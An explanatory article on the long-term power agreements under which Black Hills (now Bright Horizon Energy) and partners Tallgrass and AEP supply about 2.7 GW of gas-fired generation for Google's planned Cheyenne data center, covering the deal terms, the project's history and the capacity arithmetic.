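# The Black Hills–Google power agreements for a data center in Cheyenne, Wyoming

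## What was agreed, and who the parties are

The Black Hills–Google power agreements are long-term contracts for Black Hills Corp., a utility holding company based in Rapid City, South Dakota, to supply electricity to a data center that Google plans near Cheyenne, Wyoming. Black Hills announced them on 6 October 2026. A data center houses computers that store data and run software, including AI models, for users elsewhere. It runs day and night and needs a great deal of power. Google calls the planned center Project Tembo. McCollum (2026) reported in *Google promises to replenish local watershed at open house in Cheyenne* that the site is eight miles south of the city in the Switchgrass Industrial Park, surrounded by farmland, state land and a solar field.

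The campus would draw about four times the most power the local utility's customers have ever drawn at once. Most of the arrangement's unusual features, including the number of companies needed to supply one customer, result from this difference in size.

### The published terms

Enerdata's *Black Hills signs deal with Google to supply 2.7 GW* (2026), an energy research firm's summary of Black Hills' press release, gives the main terms. Supply runs through 2048. The project needs about 2.7 gigawatts (GW) of generation and purchased power in total, and Black Hills expects demand to ramp up between 2027 and 2030. *Black Hills to invest $1.8bn in gas power for Google data centre* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that the company also plans to put $1.8 billion of its own money into new gas-fired generation for the data center.

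The contract runs about 22 years from signing, with about 18 of those at full demand if the ramp ends in 2030. A ramp is normal for a campus of this kind because the owner opens it building by building. The supplier therefore needs the first power plants well before the last ones.

In a release of 10 June 2026, Black Hills Corp. described a 1.8 GW data center project in Cheyenne, without yet naming Google, and expected service to begin in early 2028. Under the October terms, demand rises from 2027. The earlier date may reflect a faster schedule, or only the smaller amounts of power that a site uses during construction and testing.

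The finished campus would draw 1.8 GW of power. The $1.8 billion pays for only part of the 2.7 GW of generation. Spread over the whole 2.7 GW, it would come to about $670 per kilowatt, well below the current price of new gas plants, so other companies must own or finance much of the portfolio.

Outsiders can judge the size and length of the deal far better than its economics, because the public terms omit the price, the minimum Google must pay if it uses less power than planned, and what it would owe if it left before 2048. Utilities commonly keep such provisions of individual contracts confidential, but the finances of this deal depend mostly on them. If Google filled only half of the campus, a high minimum payment would still cover the cost of the plants built for the other half. With a low minimum, Black Hills would have to find another buyer for the power or absorb the loss.

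There is some evidence that the customer was committed before the signing. By June, it had provided more than $200 million in refundable construction contributions and milestone payments, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Black Hills Corp. Updates on 1.8 Gigawatt Data Center Project Development*, a machine-written digest of the June release. That sum is substantial, though small compared with the cost of the plants.

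Google gave its own account a month after the October announcement, in *Investing in Wyoming's infrastructure, energy and workforce* (Walter, 2026). It put the investment at $17 billion and called the campus Google's first data center in the state. The company promised to capture carbon dioxide emissions and limit the strain on local water, according to *Google commits to spending $17B on AI data centers in Wyoming* (Bleizeffer, 2026). It also pledged to pay for all of its power, according to *Google Is Spending $17 Billion on a Wyoming Data Center* (Ehsan, 2026). Such a pledge is weaker than a contract term. It plainly covers the electricity Google uses, but whether it also covers new transmission lines, backup plants and any amount still unpaid on them in 2048 depends on the contracts and the regulators.

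### Power and energy, load and capacity

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity or a plant produces it. It is measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a heater that draws 2 kilowatts for three hours uses 6 kilowatt-hours. A data center's energy use is usually measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). One MWh is one megawatt drawn for one hour.

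If the campus drew its full 1.8 GW in each of the 8,760 hours of a year, it would use

1,800 MW × 8,760 h ≈ 15.8 million MWh.

An average American household uses between 10 and 11 MWh a year, so at full load the data center would use about as much electricity as one and a half million homes. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people. Data centers seldom run every machine at full capacity, though, and at 80 percent of full load the total would fall to 12.6 million MWh a year.

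Load is the power that a customer, or a whole system of customers, draws at a given moment. Capacity is the most power that a plant can deliver at a given moment. A plant with a large capacity may still produce little energy over a year. A 100 MW wind farm that averages 40 percent of its capacity produces about 350,000 MWh a year, while a 100 MW gas plant running without a break would produce 876,000 MWh. The gas plant is also "dispatchable", meaning that its operator can choose when to start it. The portfolio's annual output therefore depends not only on its 2.7 GW total but also on the mix of plants and how often each one runs.

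Supply and load on a grid must match from second to second, so utilities plan for the peak, the highest load of the year, and add a reserve in case a plant fails. This is partly why the portfolio for the Google campus is one and a half times its load.

Cheyenne's utility trades some of the energy it needs at short notice through the Western Energy Imbalance Market, a real-time power market. The market spans twelve western states, according to California grid operator CAISO's *Black Hills Corp.'s South Dakota and Wyoming electric utility subsidiaries*. Trading there helps the utility buy cheaper energy in a given hour, but it still needs enough capacity, because its neighbors may have nothing to sell on the hottest evening of the year.

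### The parties

Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, is the customer. It runs data centers around the world for its search engine, cloud business and AI models. It took over the Cheyenne campus after Crusoe, the developer that had been planning it as Project Jade, withdrew.

Black Hills is the parent company on the selling side. At the time of the June release, it had 1.37 million gas and electricity customers in eight states, from Arkansas to Montana. The company has since changed its name. In August 2025 it agreed to an all-stock merger with NorthWestern Energy, a utility group with a large business in Montana. Bloomberg Government's *Black Hills to Merge With NorthWestern in $3.6 Billion Deal* (2025) linked the merger to the surge in demand from data centers. Montana's regulators gave their final approval, one of the last hurdles, in a split vote in November 2026 (Ambarian, 2026, *Montana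 PSC approves NW Energy-Black Hills Energy merger in split vote*), and the merger closed within days.

The combined company, Bright Horizon Energy, has 2.2 million customers, and its shares have traded under the symbol HZN since 16 November. *Black Hills–NorthWestern all-stock merger closes* (2026), secwatch.observer's digest of the securities filing, lists six directors from Black Hills and five from NorthWestern. The chief executive, Brian Bird, held the same post at NorthWestern, so some of the managers who must now deliver the plants are new to the deal. Google may now have a supplier with a broader business behind it.

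Cheyenne Light, Fuel and Power is the Black Hills Corporation subsidiary that serves Cheyenne. It does business as Black Hills Energy, a trade name it shares with other Black Hills utilities. It also handles the parent company's data center business in Wyoming.

Two other companies are involved in supplying the power. Tallgrass, an energy infrastructure company whose main business has been pipelines, is building the Cheyenne Power Hub, a gas-fired generating site next to the campus. American Electric Power (AEP), of Columbus, Ohio, is one of the largest utility groups in the United States, but it has no retail service area in Wyoming. It is supplying generation, while Cheyenne Light remains the utility that serves Cheyenne.

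### How a regulated utility works

In most of the American West, a single company has the right to sell electricity in a given area, called its service territory. In return, it must serve everyone there on terms the state approves. Customers cannot switch to a rival, so a public commission regulates the company, partly as a substitute for competition. In Wyoming, this is the Public Service Commission. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales and transmission between states.

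The utility's published prices and conditions make up its tariff, with separate schedules for classes of customers such as households, shops and factories. The commission sets those prices so that the utility recovers its reasonable costs and earns a return on what it has invested. In simplified form, the revenue that the utility may collect in a year is

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base).

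The rate base is the investment in plants, lines and equipment on which the commission allows a return, minus what customers have already paid off. If a power line costs $100 million and has a 40-year life and an allowed return of 7 percent, customers pay $2.5 million toward its cost and a $7 million return in the first year, plus taxes and upkeep. After 20 years, half of the investment remains in the rate base, so the return has fallen to $3.5 million.

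Operating costs, by contrast, are passed through to customers without profit. A utility that wants its earnings to grow therefore has to keep building, and for that it needs either growing demand or old equipment to replace. A new customer the size of Google gives it an unusually large amount to build. It also creates a risk, which regulators watch for, that other customers will end up paying for equipment they never needed. How much Black Hills earns on its $1.8 billion depends on the terms for recovering that money.

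Utility commissions regulate construction as well as prices. Before building a major facility, a utility usually needs a certificate of public convenience and necessity, which is the commission's finding that the public needs the facility. Black Hills Corp. (2025) described one such case, a 99 MW plant in Rapid City, South Dakota, called Lange II. The subsidiary that wanted the plant also serves eastern Wyoming, so the Wyoming commission had to certify the need before construction could start. The company cited the retirement of older units and a larger reserve requirement. For the Cheyenne campus, Black Hills applied in January 2026 for a certificate for a substation, which steps high-voltage power down for use on the site. It also signed a separate substation agreement with the customer.

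Black Hills finished Ready Wyoming, a 260-mile transmission project, around the start of 2026. The project cost about $350 million, and the company is recovering about $300 million of that through a dedicated Wyoming transmission charge rather than general rates, according to Black Hills Corp. It took three years from approval to completion. The gas plants for Google would cost five times as much, and the demand they would serve begins to rise in 2027.

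### A small system with very large customers

Cheyenne Light's record peak load is 439 MW, a figure that Howland (2026), in *Bright Horizon utility lands Microsoft data center deals amid Wyoming buildout*, reported in late November. The record dates from July 2026. Set beside it, the other quantities look like this:

| | MW | Multiple of the record peak |
|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne Light's record peak | 439 | 1 |
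| Load of the Google campus | 1,800 | 4.1 |
| Resource portfolio for the campus | 2,700 | 6.2 |
| Near-term data center pipeline | 3,000 | 6.8 |
| Near-term pipeline and emerging requests | 5,500 | 12.5 |

Howland cites company officials for the figures in the last two rows, 3 GW of near-term projects and another 2.5 GW of "emerging opportunities". The timing of the near-term projects suggests that they include the Google campus, which would make up more than half of the 3 GW. The 2.5 GW is less certain because developers often approach several utilities with the same project, and some never build.

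An ordinary utility does not have nearly enough spare capacity to serve a 1.8 GW customer, but Cheyenne Light has worked with data centers for a decade. According to Cowboy State Daily's *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge* (2026), Microsoft was its first large-load customer, and the utility created a special tariff in response. The tariff, called Large Power Contract Service, dates from 2016 and is open to customers with a demand of 13 MW or more. Each customer negotiates its own contract, and the utility obtains energy and capacity specifically for that customer. In practice, according to the same article, a new data center should expect to build or contract for its own dispatchable power on site. The Google campus's demand would be almost 140 times the 13 MW threshold, and Cheyenne Light has never tried this method at that scale.

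Meta, the owner of Facebook, followed Microsoft in July 2024, when Black Hills Corp. (2024) announced that it would power Meta's new Cheyenne data center with energy resources chosen for that customer. Smaller developers have come too. In October 2025 Related Digital (2025), a data center developer, broke ground on a campus in the Cheyenne Business Parkway at an event Black Hills Energy attended. The first tenant is CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. The first building offers 88 MW for computers and the whole campus up to 302 MW, not counting power for cooling and other needs. The campus total is a sixth of Google's request, but it would have been exceptionally large in most years of Cheyenne Light's history.

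Microsoft made further agreements for data centers in November 2026, no more than seven weeks after the Google announcement. Black Hills is therefore relying on more than one customer for its growth in Cheyenne. Google's load is still by far the largest it has announced there, and the utility will have to serve its other customers while it builds for a load four times the size of its present system.

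## How the project passed from Crusoe to Google

Crusoe, a Denver company that builds data centers and rents out computing power for AI, announced the campus with Tallgrass in July 2025. The first stage was to draw 1.8 GW, and the design allowed for expansion to 10 GW. According to AP News' *Cheyenne to host massive AI data center* (2025), the first stage would use more electricity than all the homes in Wyoming combined. Cheyenne's mayor, Patrick Collins, called the project "a game changer". Wyoming offered plenty of inexpensive power and cool air that lowers the cost of cooling computers.

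The two companies planned to develop the power plants and the data center side by side. Tallgrass would own the gas plants, and Crusoe would develop the buildings. They also needed the campus to be used by a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run data centers on the largest scale.

The land had been a ranch for sixty years. In August 2026, measuredai, a newsletter that follows data center construction through permits and filings, traced the approvals. Laramie County received the rezoning request in July 2025 and granted it without conditions in October. In December, the ranch's owner, the Lazy D Grazing Association, transferred the land to a Tallgrass subsidiary. The county commissioners unanimously approved the site plans for the data center and the power plant on 6 January 2026. The industrial park covers 1,375 acres, with 716 for the data center and 659 for generation.

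Within about six months of the announcement, Crusoe had permission to build but apparently no firm contract. In June 2026 it reported that its contracted capacity was approaching 5 GW, a total that did not include Cheyenne.

### The handover

On 9 June 2026, the day of that report, Crusoe also said it had "paused its development activities" in Cheyenne at its customer's request. Black Hills Corp. (2026) announced the next morning that the project "has not been paused", that Crusoe was no longer the development partner, and that the utility was working directly with the customer.

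The two statements are literally compatible, since Crusoe was describing its own work and Black Hills was describing the whole project. But a pause suggests that Crusoe might come back, and Black Hills' release implied that it probably would not. The permits support Black Hills on this point. The stormwater permit that the builder, DPR Construction, held for the data center site ended on 8 June, and no new permit replaced it. That also suggests that work on the data center had stopped, and that Black Hills was too positive in saying everything was progressing "as planned". Black Hills did begin building its substation for the campus on 10 June.

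According to measuredai, Bloomberg reported on 11 June that Google had raised concerns about cost and timetable while Crusoe was in charge. Public information supports the concern about timing. In February, Black Hills' management expected service to begin in the first quarter of 2027, but by June the date had moved to early 2028. Crusoe may not have caused the delay, because the power plants depended on their own permits and deliveries. No public figures show whether costs had risen, or by how much.

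Google was already dealing directly with the other parties. On 14 May the county's planning director told a hearing that the county had met Google the week before. Cheyenne Light had signed an equipment agreement with its prospective customer on 22 April, seven weeks before Crusoe's statement. Linn Evans, then chief executive of Black Hills, told investors in August that Crusoe's exit had not affected the negotiations, because Black Hills had insisted on negotiating with the end user from "essentially day 1". He had reason to reassure them, but the April agreement supports his account. Crusoe could leave without ending the power deal because the customer had its own agreement with the utility.

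Google first appeared in the county record in a site plan document of 30 June 2026, which named it, acting through a subsidiary called Jupiter Star Holdings, as the project's developer and owner. On 8 July the county told residents in a memorandum that Crusoe had withdrawn and that Project Jade had been renamed Project Tembo. Oladimeji (2026) reported the change a week later in *Google Revealed As Customer Behind 2.7GW Data Center Campus Near Cheyenne, Wyoming*. The 2.7 GW in the title matches the planned generating capacity, not the load.

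Google did not firmly commit to Cheyenne until the October agreements. In a petition to the Public Service Commission on 5 August, it described itself as "considering development" there. AEP had bought fuel cells for the campus to make electricity from natural gas without burning it, but Google could have sent them to another site if the Cheyenne project did not go ahead.

On 6 November, a day after Google announced its investment, Crusoe said that Google had acquired the site. It said the sale completed its "pre-development work" of finding the location, obtaining approvals and planning the power supply. Crusoe did not give a price or mention the pause it had announced five months earlier. Its account is flattering, since a company that was simply finishing its job would have had no reason to announce a pause. The two companies still work together, and Crusoe is developing another Google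 campus, now under construction near Amarillo, Texas.

Exactly what Google bought is less clear. Tallgrass had owned the land since December 2025, and in August measuredai still described the data center as being on Tallgrass's land. Crusoe may therefore have sold its plans, approvals and rights to use the site. Any purchase of the land would then be a separate deal between Google and Tallgrass.

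### What Google changed

Google's plan is smaller than the one the county had approved in January.

| | Crusoe's plan | Google's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data center buildings | 5 | 4 |
| Total floor area (million sq ft) | 4.0 | 3.08 |
| Peak construction workforce | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Load (GW) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Load per square foot (watts) | 450 | 584 |

The four data center buildings account for 2.84 million square feet, an average of 710,000 each. Offices, logistics and network buildings take up the other 240,000.

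The buildings are smaller but the load is unchanged, so each square foot must now take about 30 percent more power. Google may intend to pack its machines more densely, or Crusoe may have allowed more spare room. The change makes little difference to Black Hills, which still has to supply 1.8 GW. The smaller workforce matters more to Cheyenne, which has to house the workers. The workforce has fallen by half and the floor area by less than a quarter, which would make sense if Google puts up the buildings one after another instead of all at once.

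The county's planning director expected construction to last until 2031, but Black Hills expects demand to stop rising in 2030. Either the last year of work will add little load or one of the dates is approximate.

Google will own the buildings and a set of batteries on its own side of the electricity meter, but none of the plants that generate the power. It also had the option of owning the plants, having completed its purchase of Intersect Power, which develops data centers together with their own power plants, in March 2026. The deal valued Intersect at $5.9 billion. In Cheyenne, other companies already owned the turbines and fuel cells when Google took over the project, and Google kept that arrangement.

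The 10 GW campus in the original announcement is only a possibility for now. Google plans four buildings, and the agreements with Black Hills cover only the 1.8 GW stage. But Tallgrass bought about 640 more acres next to the industrial park in July 2026, which would leave room to expand.

### The $17 billion

The $17 billion investment that Google announced on 5 November, as Walter reported, is modest for its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025. By August 2026 it had twice raised its forecast for the year, to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and expected to spend significantly more in 2027. At the 2026 rate, $17 billion is about one month's spending, and Google will spread it over several years. Alphabet can plainly afford the campus but has more trouble finding sites with enough power, which helps explain why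 Google took over a half-prepared project in Wyoming instead of starting a new one.

Press reports have also put the data center and its power plants together at roughly $50 billion. Adding the power plants to Google's $17 billion does not produce that figure. Tallgrass puts its investment in the power hub at more than $7 billion, AEP expects to spend $4 billion on the fuel cells, and Black Hills plans to spend $1.8 billion on gas-fired generation. If none of these sums overlap, they come to about $13 billion, and

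$17 billion + $13 billion = $30 billion.

Computers most likely account for the remaining $20 billion or so. In an AI data center, the chips and the machines around them usually cost more than the building, and their owner replaces them several times during the building's life. Companies often leave them out when they announce a local investment. Google's $17 billion for 1.8 GW comes to $9.4 billion per gigawatt, roughly the cost of such buildings with electrical and cooling equipment but without computers. A larger estimate could also include later stages of the campus.

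The announcement's wording leaves some doubt about who is spending the $17 billion. Telecompaper's *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system* attributes the sum to a project "with" Tallgrass, Black Hills, AEP and Related Digital, the developer of the CoreWeave campus in Cheyenne. If the figure included all the power plants, only about $4 billion would remain for Google's buildings, or $2.3 billion per gigawatt, far too little for a data center of this size. Most of the $17 billion is therefore probably Google's own spending on the campus.

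### The generation reservation agreement

Large gas turbines can take years to deliver, and manufacturers hold a place in the production queue only for buyers who pay in installments. In the spring of 2026 Cheyenne Light had to start paying if it wanted its own plants to be ready in time, but it had no contract yet to sell their output. The agreement of 22 April dealt with this problem. Black Hills Corp.'s *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's second-quarter report to investors, calls it "a bridge agreement" to cover the period until the final contracts.

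Google, the customer that the report does not name, advanced cash to Cheyenne Light. The utility used the cash to pay suppliers, as installments fell due, for equipment that would go into plants it might itself own. If the parties neither reached a final deal nor extended the agreement, the utility would have to repay the money.

Black Hills disclosed a sum of $201 million in early May, about two weeks after the signing, and had received $285 million by 30 June. In July the two sides raised the total to $377 million and set a new maturity date of 31 August. In August, Evans said the reserved equipment would not cover the whole 1.8 GW.

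The advances meant that Black Hills did not have to find the cash itself while it negotiated, but they were refundable. If the talks had failed, Black Hills would have owed Google $377 million, most of which would already have gone to manufacturers, and would have been left with turbine orders and no customer for the power. It could probably have sold its places in the queue, since other utilities and data center developers want the same machines, though perhaps not before the repayment was due.

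Black Hills could have repaid Google, but with some strain. At the end of June it had $71.5 million in cash and $657 million of unused borrowing capacity, so repaying $377 million would have taken about half of what it could raise at short notice. The company listed that borrowing capacity, short-term loans and the sale of new shares as possible sources. Share sales had raised only $50 million in the first half of the year, so most of the money would have had to come from lenders. The company's main credit agreement limits its debt to 65 percent of its total capital but does not count the advances as debt. Debt calculated this way was 53 percent of capital, and borrowing to repay Google would have raised that percentage.

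The company used two names for the money, and the difference affects its profits. Its June release called the payments refundable "contributions in aid of construction", while the quarterly report listed them as "refundable advances for construction", a debt due within a year. A contribution is usually money that a customer gives toward equipment and does not get back, and the utility cannot normally earn a return on equipment paid for this way. An advance is closer to a loan. Once the utility has repaid it with its own money, it can seek a return on that investment.

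The maturity date passed five weeks before the final agreements of 6 October, and it is unclear what happened to the advances. The two sides had already extended the agreement once and had good reason to extend it again because a deal was close. At the signing, Black Hills could have repaid Google, credited the money against future bills or kept it for a time as security. The utility's tariff does not resolve the question because, as measuredai found, none of its provisions for large customers cover money from customers for generation equipment.

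Given the $1.8 billion investment that Pattanaik reported, repayment is the most likely outcome, either at once or in stages. The $377 million is about a fifth of that sum. If Google's cash stayed in the plants as a permanent contribution, Black Hills would have less to finance but would also earn a return on a smaller investment.

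## The power plants and how they add up to 2.7 GW

In November, Google named three sources of power for the campus, according to Ehsan: Tallgrass's power plants, Black Hills' power plants, and AEP's fuel cells. All three run on natural gas. Tallgrass's plants take up two rows in this table because the company is installing two kinds of turbine that do different jobs.

| Source | Owner | Capacity at the site (MW) | Cost | Start |
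|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two combined-cycle units | Tallgrass | 1,160 | More than $7 billion, including the small turbines | Probably after early 2028 |
| Small simple-cycle turbines | Tallgrass | 670 to 1,040 | Included above | In time for the first load |
| Fuel cells | AEP (92%), Basalt funds (8%) | 702 | $4 billion | In full by December 2028 |
| New gas-fired generation | Black Hills | Unclear | $1.8 billion | Unclear |

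The capacity figures for Tallgrass come from mid-2026 permits and filings, which predate the power agreements. The company told FERC in July that its choice of machines was "not yet final and may change". AEP's figures date from October and November.

### Tallgrass's large turbines

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. A compressor squeezes air, burners heat it with a gas flame, and the hot gases expand through rows of blades and spin them. The blades drive the compressor and a generator. In a simple-cycle plant, the exhaust leaves through a stack at about 500°C and carries away more than half of the fuel's energy. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to boil water and drives a second turbine with the steam, which produces about 50% more electricity from the same amount of gas.

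Engineers compare power plants by heat rate, the fuel energy a plant uses to produce one megawatt-hour of electricity. In the United States, they measure it in British thermal units (Btu). A megawatt-hour equals 3.4 million Btu, so a plant that wasted no energy would have a heat rate of 3.4 million. A modern combined-cycle plant needs about 6.5 million Btu and a small simple-cycle turbine about 10 million, so the small turbine burns about 50% more gas to produce the same electricity.

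Tallgrass is building two combined-cycle units around Mitsubishi's M501JAC, one of the largest gas turbines on the market. Mitsubishi announced the order in May 2026 and planned to start delivering major components in July. Under the standard conditions that manufacturers use for ratings, at sea level and 15°C, the pair can produce 1.33 GW. The site lies about 6,200 feet above sea level, where the air is thinner. Each turbine takes in less air there and can burn less gas, which cuts the output by 12.7 percent:

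1,330 MW × (1 − 0.127) ≈ 1,160 MW, or 580 MW for each unit.

Tallgrass puts its total investment at more than $7 billion. That presumably covers the small turbines, the substation and other work on the site as well as the two large units, because $7 billion for the large units alone would be about $6,000 per kilowatt, an implausibly high price even in the present turbine shortage. The total comes to about $3,200 per kilowatt when divided by the 2.20 GW that all the permitted turbines at the site can produce.

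### The small turbines

The rest of Tallgrass's fleet consists of dozens of simple-cycle turbines. Many are aeroderivative, meaning they are adapted from aircraft engines, and some arrive on trailers. They burn more gas per megawatt-hour, but they are quick to install and can start in minutes.

Temporary turbines will supply the first data center load until the large units are ready. They will also provide the outside power that the large units need to start. Permanent small turbines will then add to the large units' output and replace the lost power when a large unit stops.

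The number of turbines is still uncertain. Wyoming issued an air permit for them on 2 July 2026, and on 21 July Tallgrass applied to change the list of turbines.

| | Permit of 2 July | Requested change |
|---|---|---|
| Large turbines | 2 | 2 |
| Small turbines | 40 | 54 |
| Whole fleet under standard conditions (GW) | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Whole fleet at the site (GW) | 2.20 | 1.83 |
| Small turbines at the site (GW) | 1.04 | 0.67 |

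The last row is the fleet's rating at the site minus the 1.16 GW of the large units. Of the 40 small turbines in the original permit, 24 are temporary. The requested fleet has 30 Baker Hughes and 24 Mitsubishi machines in place of the earlier GE Vernova models.

The requested fleet's small turbines could produce 1.25 GW under standard conditions, but their site rating is 0.67 GW, which is 46 percent lower. Altitude cannot explain a gap that large, because air pressure at 6,200 feet is only about a fifth lower than at sea level. Tallgrass may have left out turbines that would stand idle while others ran. The small turbines could then produce more than 0.67 GW in an emergency, if the permit allowed it.

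The application was still pending in August. If the state grants it, the site will have about 370 MW less turbine capacity, even though Google's load has not fallen. Black Hills' decision to build its own gas plants could explain some of the reduction. Turbine supply may be another reason, since a developer in a hurry has to take the models manufacturers can deliver.

### AEP's fuel cells

A fuel cell makes electricity by a chemical reaction, with no flame and no spinning parts. In the solid-oxide cells that AEP is buying from Bloom Energy, a California manufacturer, a hot ceramic layer separates air from fuel. Heat and steam first break the natural gas down into hydrogen and carbon monoxide. On the air side, oxygen picks up electrons and becomes charged, which lets it pass through the ceramic to the fuel side. There it reacts with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide and gives up the electrons.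 The electrons flow back to the air side through a wire as electric current. The reaction also produces water, carbon dioxide and heat.

A single fuel cell produces very little power, so Bloom packs many of them into each cabinet. AEP will install the cabinets in three yards on 86.8 acres that it leases from Tallgrass. A fault in one cabinet barely affects the plant's output, while a fault in a large turbine can remove 580 MW at once. The cells use roughly as much gas per megawatt-hour as a combined-cycle plant. They work best at a steady output, which suits a data center that runs day and night, but they gradually lose power, and their owner has to replace them every several years.

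The plant belongs to Cheyenne Fuel Cell LLC. AEP owns 92 percent of the company, and funds that Basalt Infrastructure Partners advises own the other 8 percent, according to Williams (2026) in *AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant*. Google has agreed to take the output for 20 years. AEP bought the fuel cells for about $2.65 billion in January 2026, which leaves $1.35 billion of its planned $4 billion investment for the rest of the plant.

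The fuel cells cost about $5,700 per kilowatt, far more than Tallgrass's turbines, though a federal tax credit should reduce the cost. The fuel cells' main advantage is speed. Williams reports that AEP says their modular design could start supplying power sooner than a conventional plant. Paying more for power in 2028 may make sense for Google because its computers lose value every month they stand idle.

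Sources give three different capacities for this plant. The air permit allows up to 900 MW, Tallgrass's July filing with FERC described about 650 MW, and AEP announced 702 MW in October. AEP may have enlarged the plant between July and October, or the 650 MW figure may exclude the power the plant itself uses. The 702 MW figure is the most recent and is the one in the contract with Google.

### Black Hills' own plant

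Much less is known about the generation that Black Hills will own. Press accounts of the October announcement, including Pattanaik's, give its cost ($1.8 billion) and fuel, but not its capacity, location or completion date. There may be more than one plant, since the money could pay for several.

At $3,200 per kilowatt, the average for Tallgrass's permitted turbines, $1.8 billion would buy about 560 MW, and at $2,500 per kilowatt it would buy 720 MW. These are guesses at Black Hills's price, but they make it very unlikely that the company is building more than a third of the 2.7 GW portfolio.

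According to Williams, under the October agreements Black Hills will provide up to 590 MW of "grid service", which is power that reaches the campus over the utility's own network. It will also manage about 2.1 GW of contracted resources, which are plants that belong to others, through a private microgrid, a local network that can run on its own plants. Lines from all of Tallgrass's turbines and AEP's fuel cells meet at one substation, and about 20 lines, each a mile and a half long, carry the power from there to the data center.

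Cheyenne Light cannot supply 590 MW from its existing plants, which already serve other customers. That amount is a third more than the record peak of 439 MW that Howland reported for all the utility's customers together. The utility's 2026 resource plan also provides no capacity for customers on the Large Power Contract Service (LPCS) tariff. The 590 MW of grid service must therefore come from new plants or from purchases elsewhere.

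The new generation that Black Hills will own is the obvious candidate to supply the grid service. Its probable size, 560 to 720 MW, fits well, and Google named no other possible source. But the utility could also buy part of the power on the market. Schlachter (2026), who manages Black Hills' western market program, said at a July briefing that the company serves large customers with a mix of market energy, contracted resources and its own plants. It has relied on market energy for Microsoft and Meta. For Google, market purchases might matter most in the first years, before Black Hills finishes building.

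The 2.7 GW total does not include Google's own batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it. They can cover a brief interruption or smooth out sudden changes in the computers' demand, but they cannot replace a power plant for days.

### Adding up the portfolio

The two amounts that Williams gives add up to 2.69 GW, which matches the total of about 2.7 GW that Enerdata took from Black Hills' press release. This match is good evidence that Williams' breakdown is correct, even though it comes from a trade publication. Black Hills' $1.8 billion of generation must then be part of one of the two amounts, rather than an addition to the 2.7 GW.

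The 2,100 MW subtotal, the 590 MW, and the ratings of the large turbines and fuel cells in the next table are published figures. The 238 MW for small turbines is only the remainder needed to make the figures add up.

| Resource | MW |
|---|---|
| Two combined-cycle units | 1,160 |
| Fuel cells | 702 |
| Small turbines (remainder) | 238 |
| Contracted resources | 2,100 |
| Grid service | 590 |
| Total | 2,690 |

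Tallgrass plans more than enough small turbines to supply the 238 MW. Even the smaller fleet it requested in July includes 670 MW of them at the site. The extra capacity could be temporary turbines, to be removed once the large units are running, or spares that Black Hills does not count.

Black Hills' own $1.8 billion of generation makes much more sense as the source of the grid service, at about $3,050 per kilowatt, than as the source of the 238 MW. If it supplied the 238 MW, it would cost more than $7,500 per kilowatt, nearly a third more than the fuel cells and more than twice the average for Tallgrass's turbines.

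The rating Black Hills used for the turbines is uncertain. If it used the standard rating of 1.33 GW for the two large units, these and the fuel cells would account for 2.03 GW, and the contracted resources would need only 70 MW from small turbines. The total would still be 2.7 GW on paper, but the plants would deliver about 170 MW less at Cheyenne's altitude. A utility planning for a real load would normally use the lower site rating.

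### Is the load still 1.8 GW?

The October terms state the size of the portfolio but not the load. The 1.8 GW figure comes from Black Hills Corp.'s June release and its second-quarter report in August. Google could in principle have agreed to a larger load in the final contracts, so the October portfolio needs checking against the utility's rules.

The LPCS tariff requires each customer to have capacity equal to at least 115 percent of its actual peak load in a month. For a 1.8 GW peak, the minimum is

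1.8 GW × 1.15 = 2.07 GW.

The contracted resources of about 2.1 GW are almost exactly this amount. They could support a peak of at most 1.83 GW, so Black Hills appears to have planned them for a load of 1.8 GW. The load is very probably still 1.8 GW, which makes the 2.7 GW portfolio 150 percent of the load. If the grid service also counted toward the rule, the whole portfolio could support a load of 2.35 GW, but Black Hills would then have no spare capacity beyond the legal minimum, and the four buildings that Google designed for 1.8 GW would have to take 30 percent more power.

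Some press accounts have misstated the campus's size. Ehsan gave it as 2.7 GW, which is the capacity of the whole power portfolio and overstates the campus's maximum demand by half. MATR's *Google Commits $17 Billion to Wyoming Data Center Expansion* (2026) called the campus a 702-megawatt facility, which understates that demand by about three-fifths. The 702 MW is the capacity of AEP's fuel cell plant, as Telecompaper correctly reported.

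The 2.7 GW figure in July press reports, three months before the announcement, probably came from the air permit, which allows Tallgrass to install turbines with a standard rating of 2.76 GW. The permit figure includes the temporary turbines but excludes the fuel cells and the grid service. Its similarity to the October total seems to be a coincidence.

### Why the campus needs so much spare capacity

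Most utilities keep a reserve of 15 to 20 percent above their peak load. This is enough because they have many plants, and the largest is only a small part of the total. At Cheyenne, each of the two large units could supply almost a third of the campus.

Suppose that Google had only the 2.07 GW required under the tariff and one of the large units failed at full load. The remaining capacity would be

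2,070 − 580 = 1,490 MW,

which is 310 MW too little. With the whole portfolio, the same failure would leave 2,110 MW, enough for the campus and a margin of 17 percent. The grid service of 590 MW is almost the same size as one large unit. This may be deliberate, since a planner would want a backup that could replace the largest machine on the site. Another possible reason is the size of the connection. Tallgrass has designed it to limit the flow from its site to the utility's network to 600 MW, and similar limits may apply in the other direction.

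Maintenance adds to the need because a large turbine has to stop for planned work, sometimes for weeks. If the other large turbine failed during that time, the portfolio would shrink to 1,530 MW, 270 MW below full load. The small turbines not counted in the 2.7 GW could cover the shortfall if Tallgrass keeps enough of them. Google could also slow down some of its computing, which is less disruptive for training an AI model than for running a search engine.

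The two large units and the fuel cells can together produce 1,862 MW, only slightly more than the campus will draw. On a normal day, they could supply nearly all of its power at a low fuel cost, and the small turbines and the grid service would be mostly idle. Plants that seldom run still have to be paid for, so a large part of the portfolio's cost will go toward reliability.

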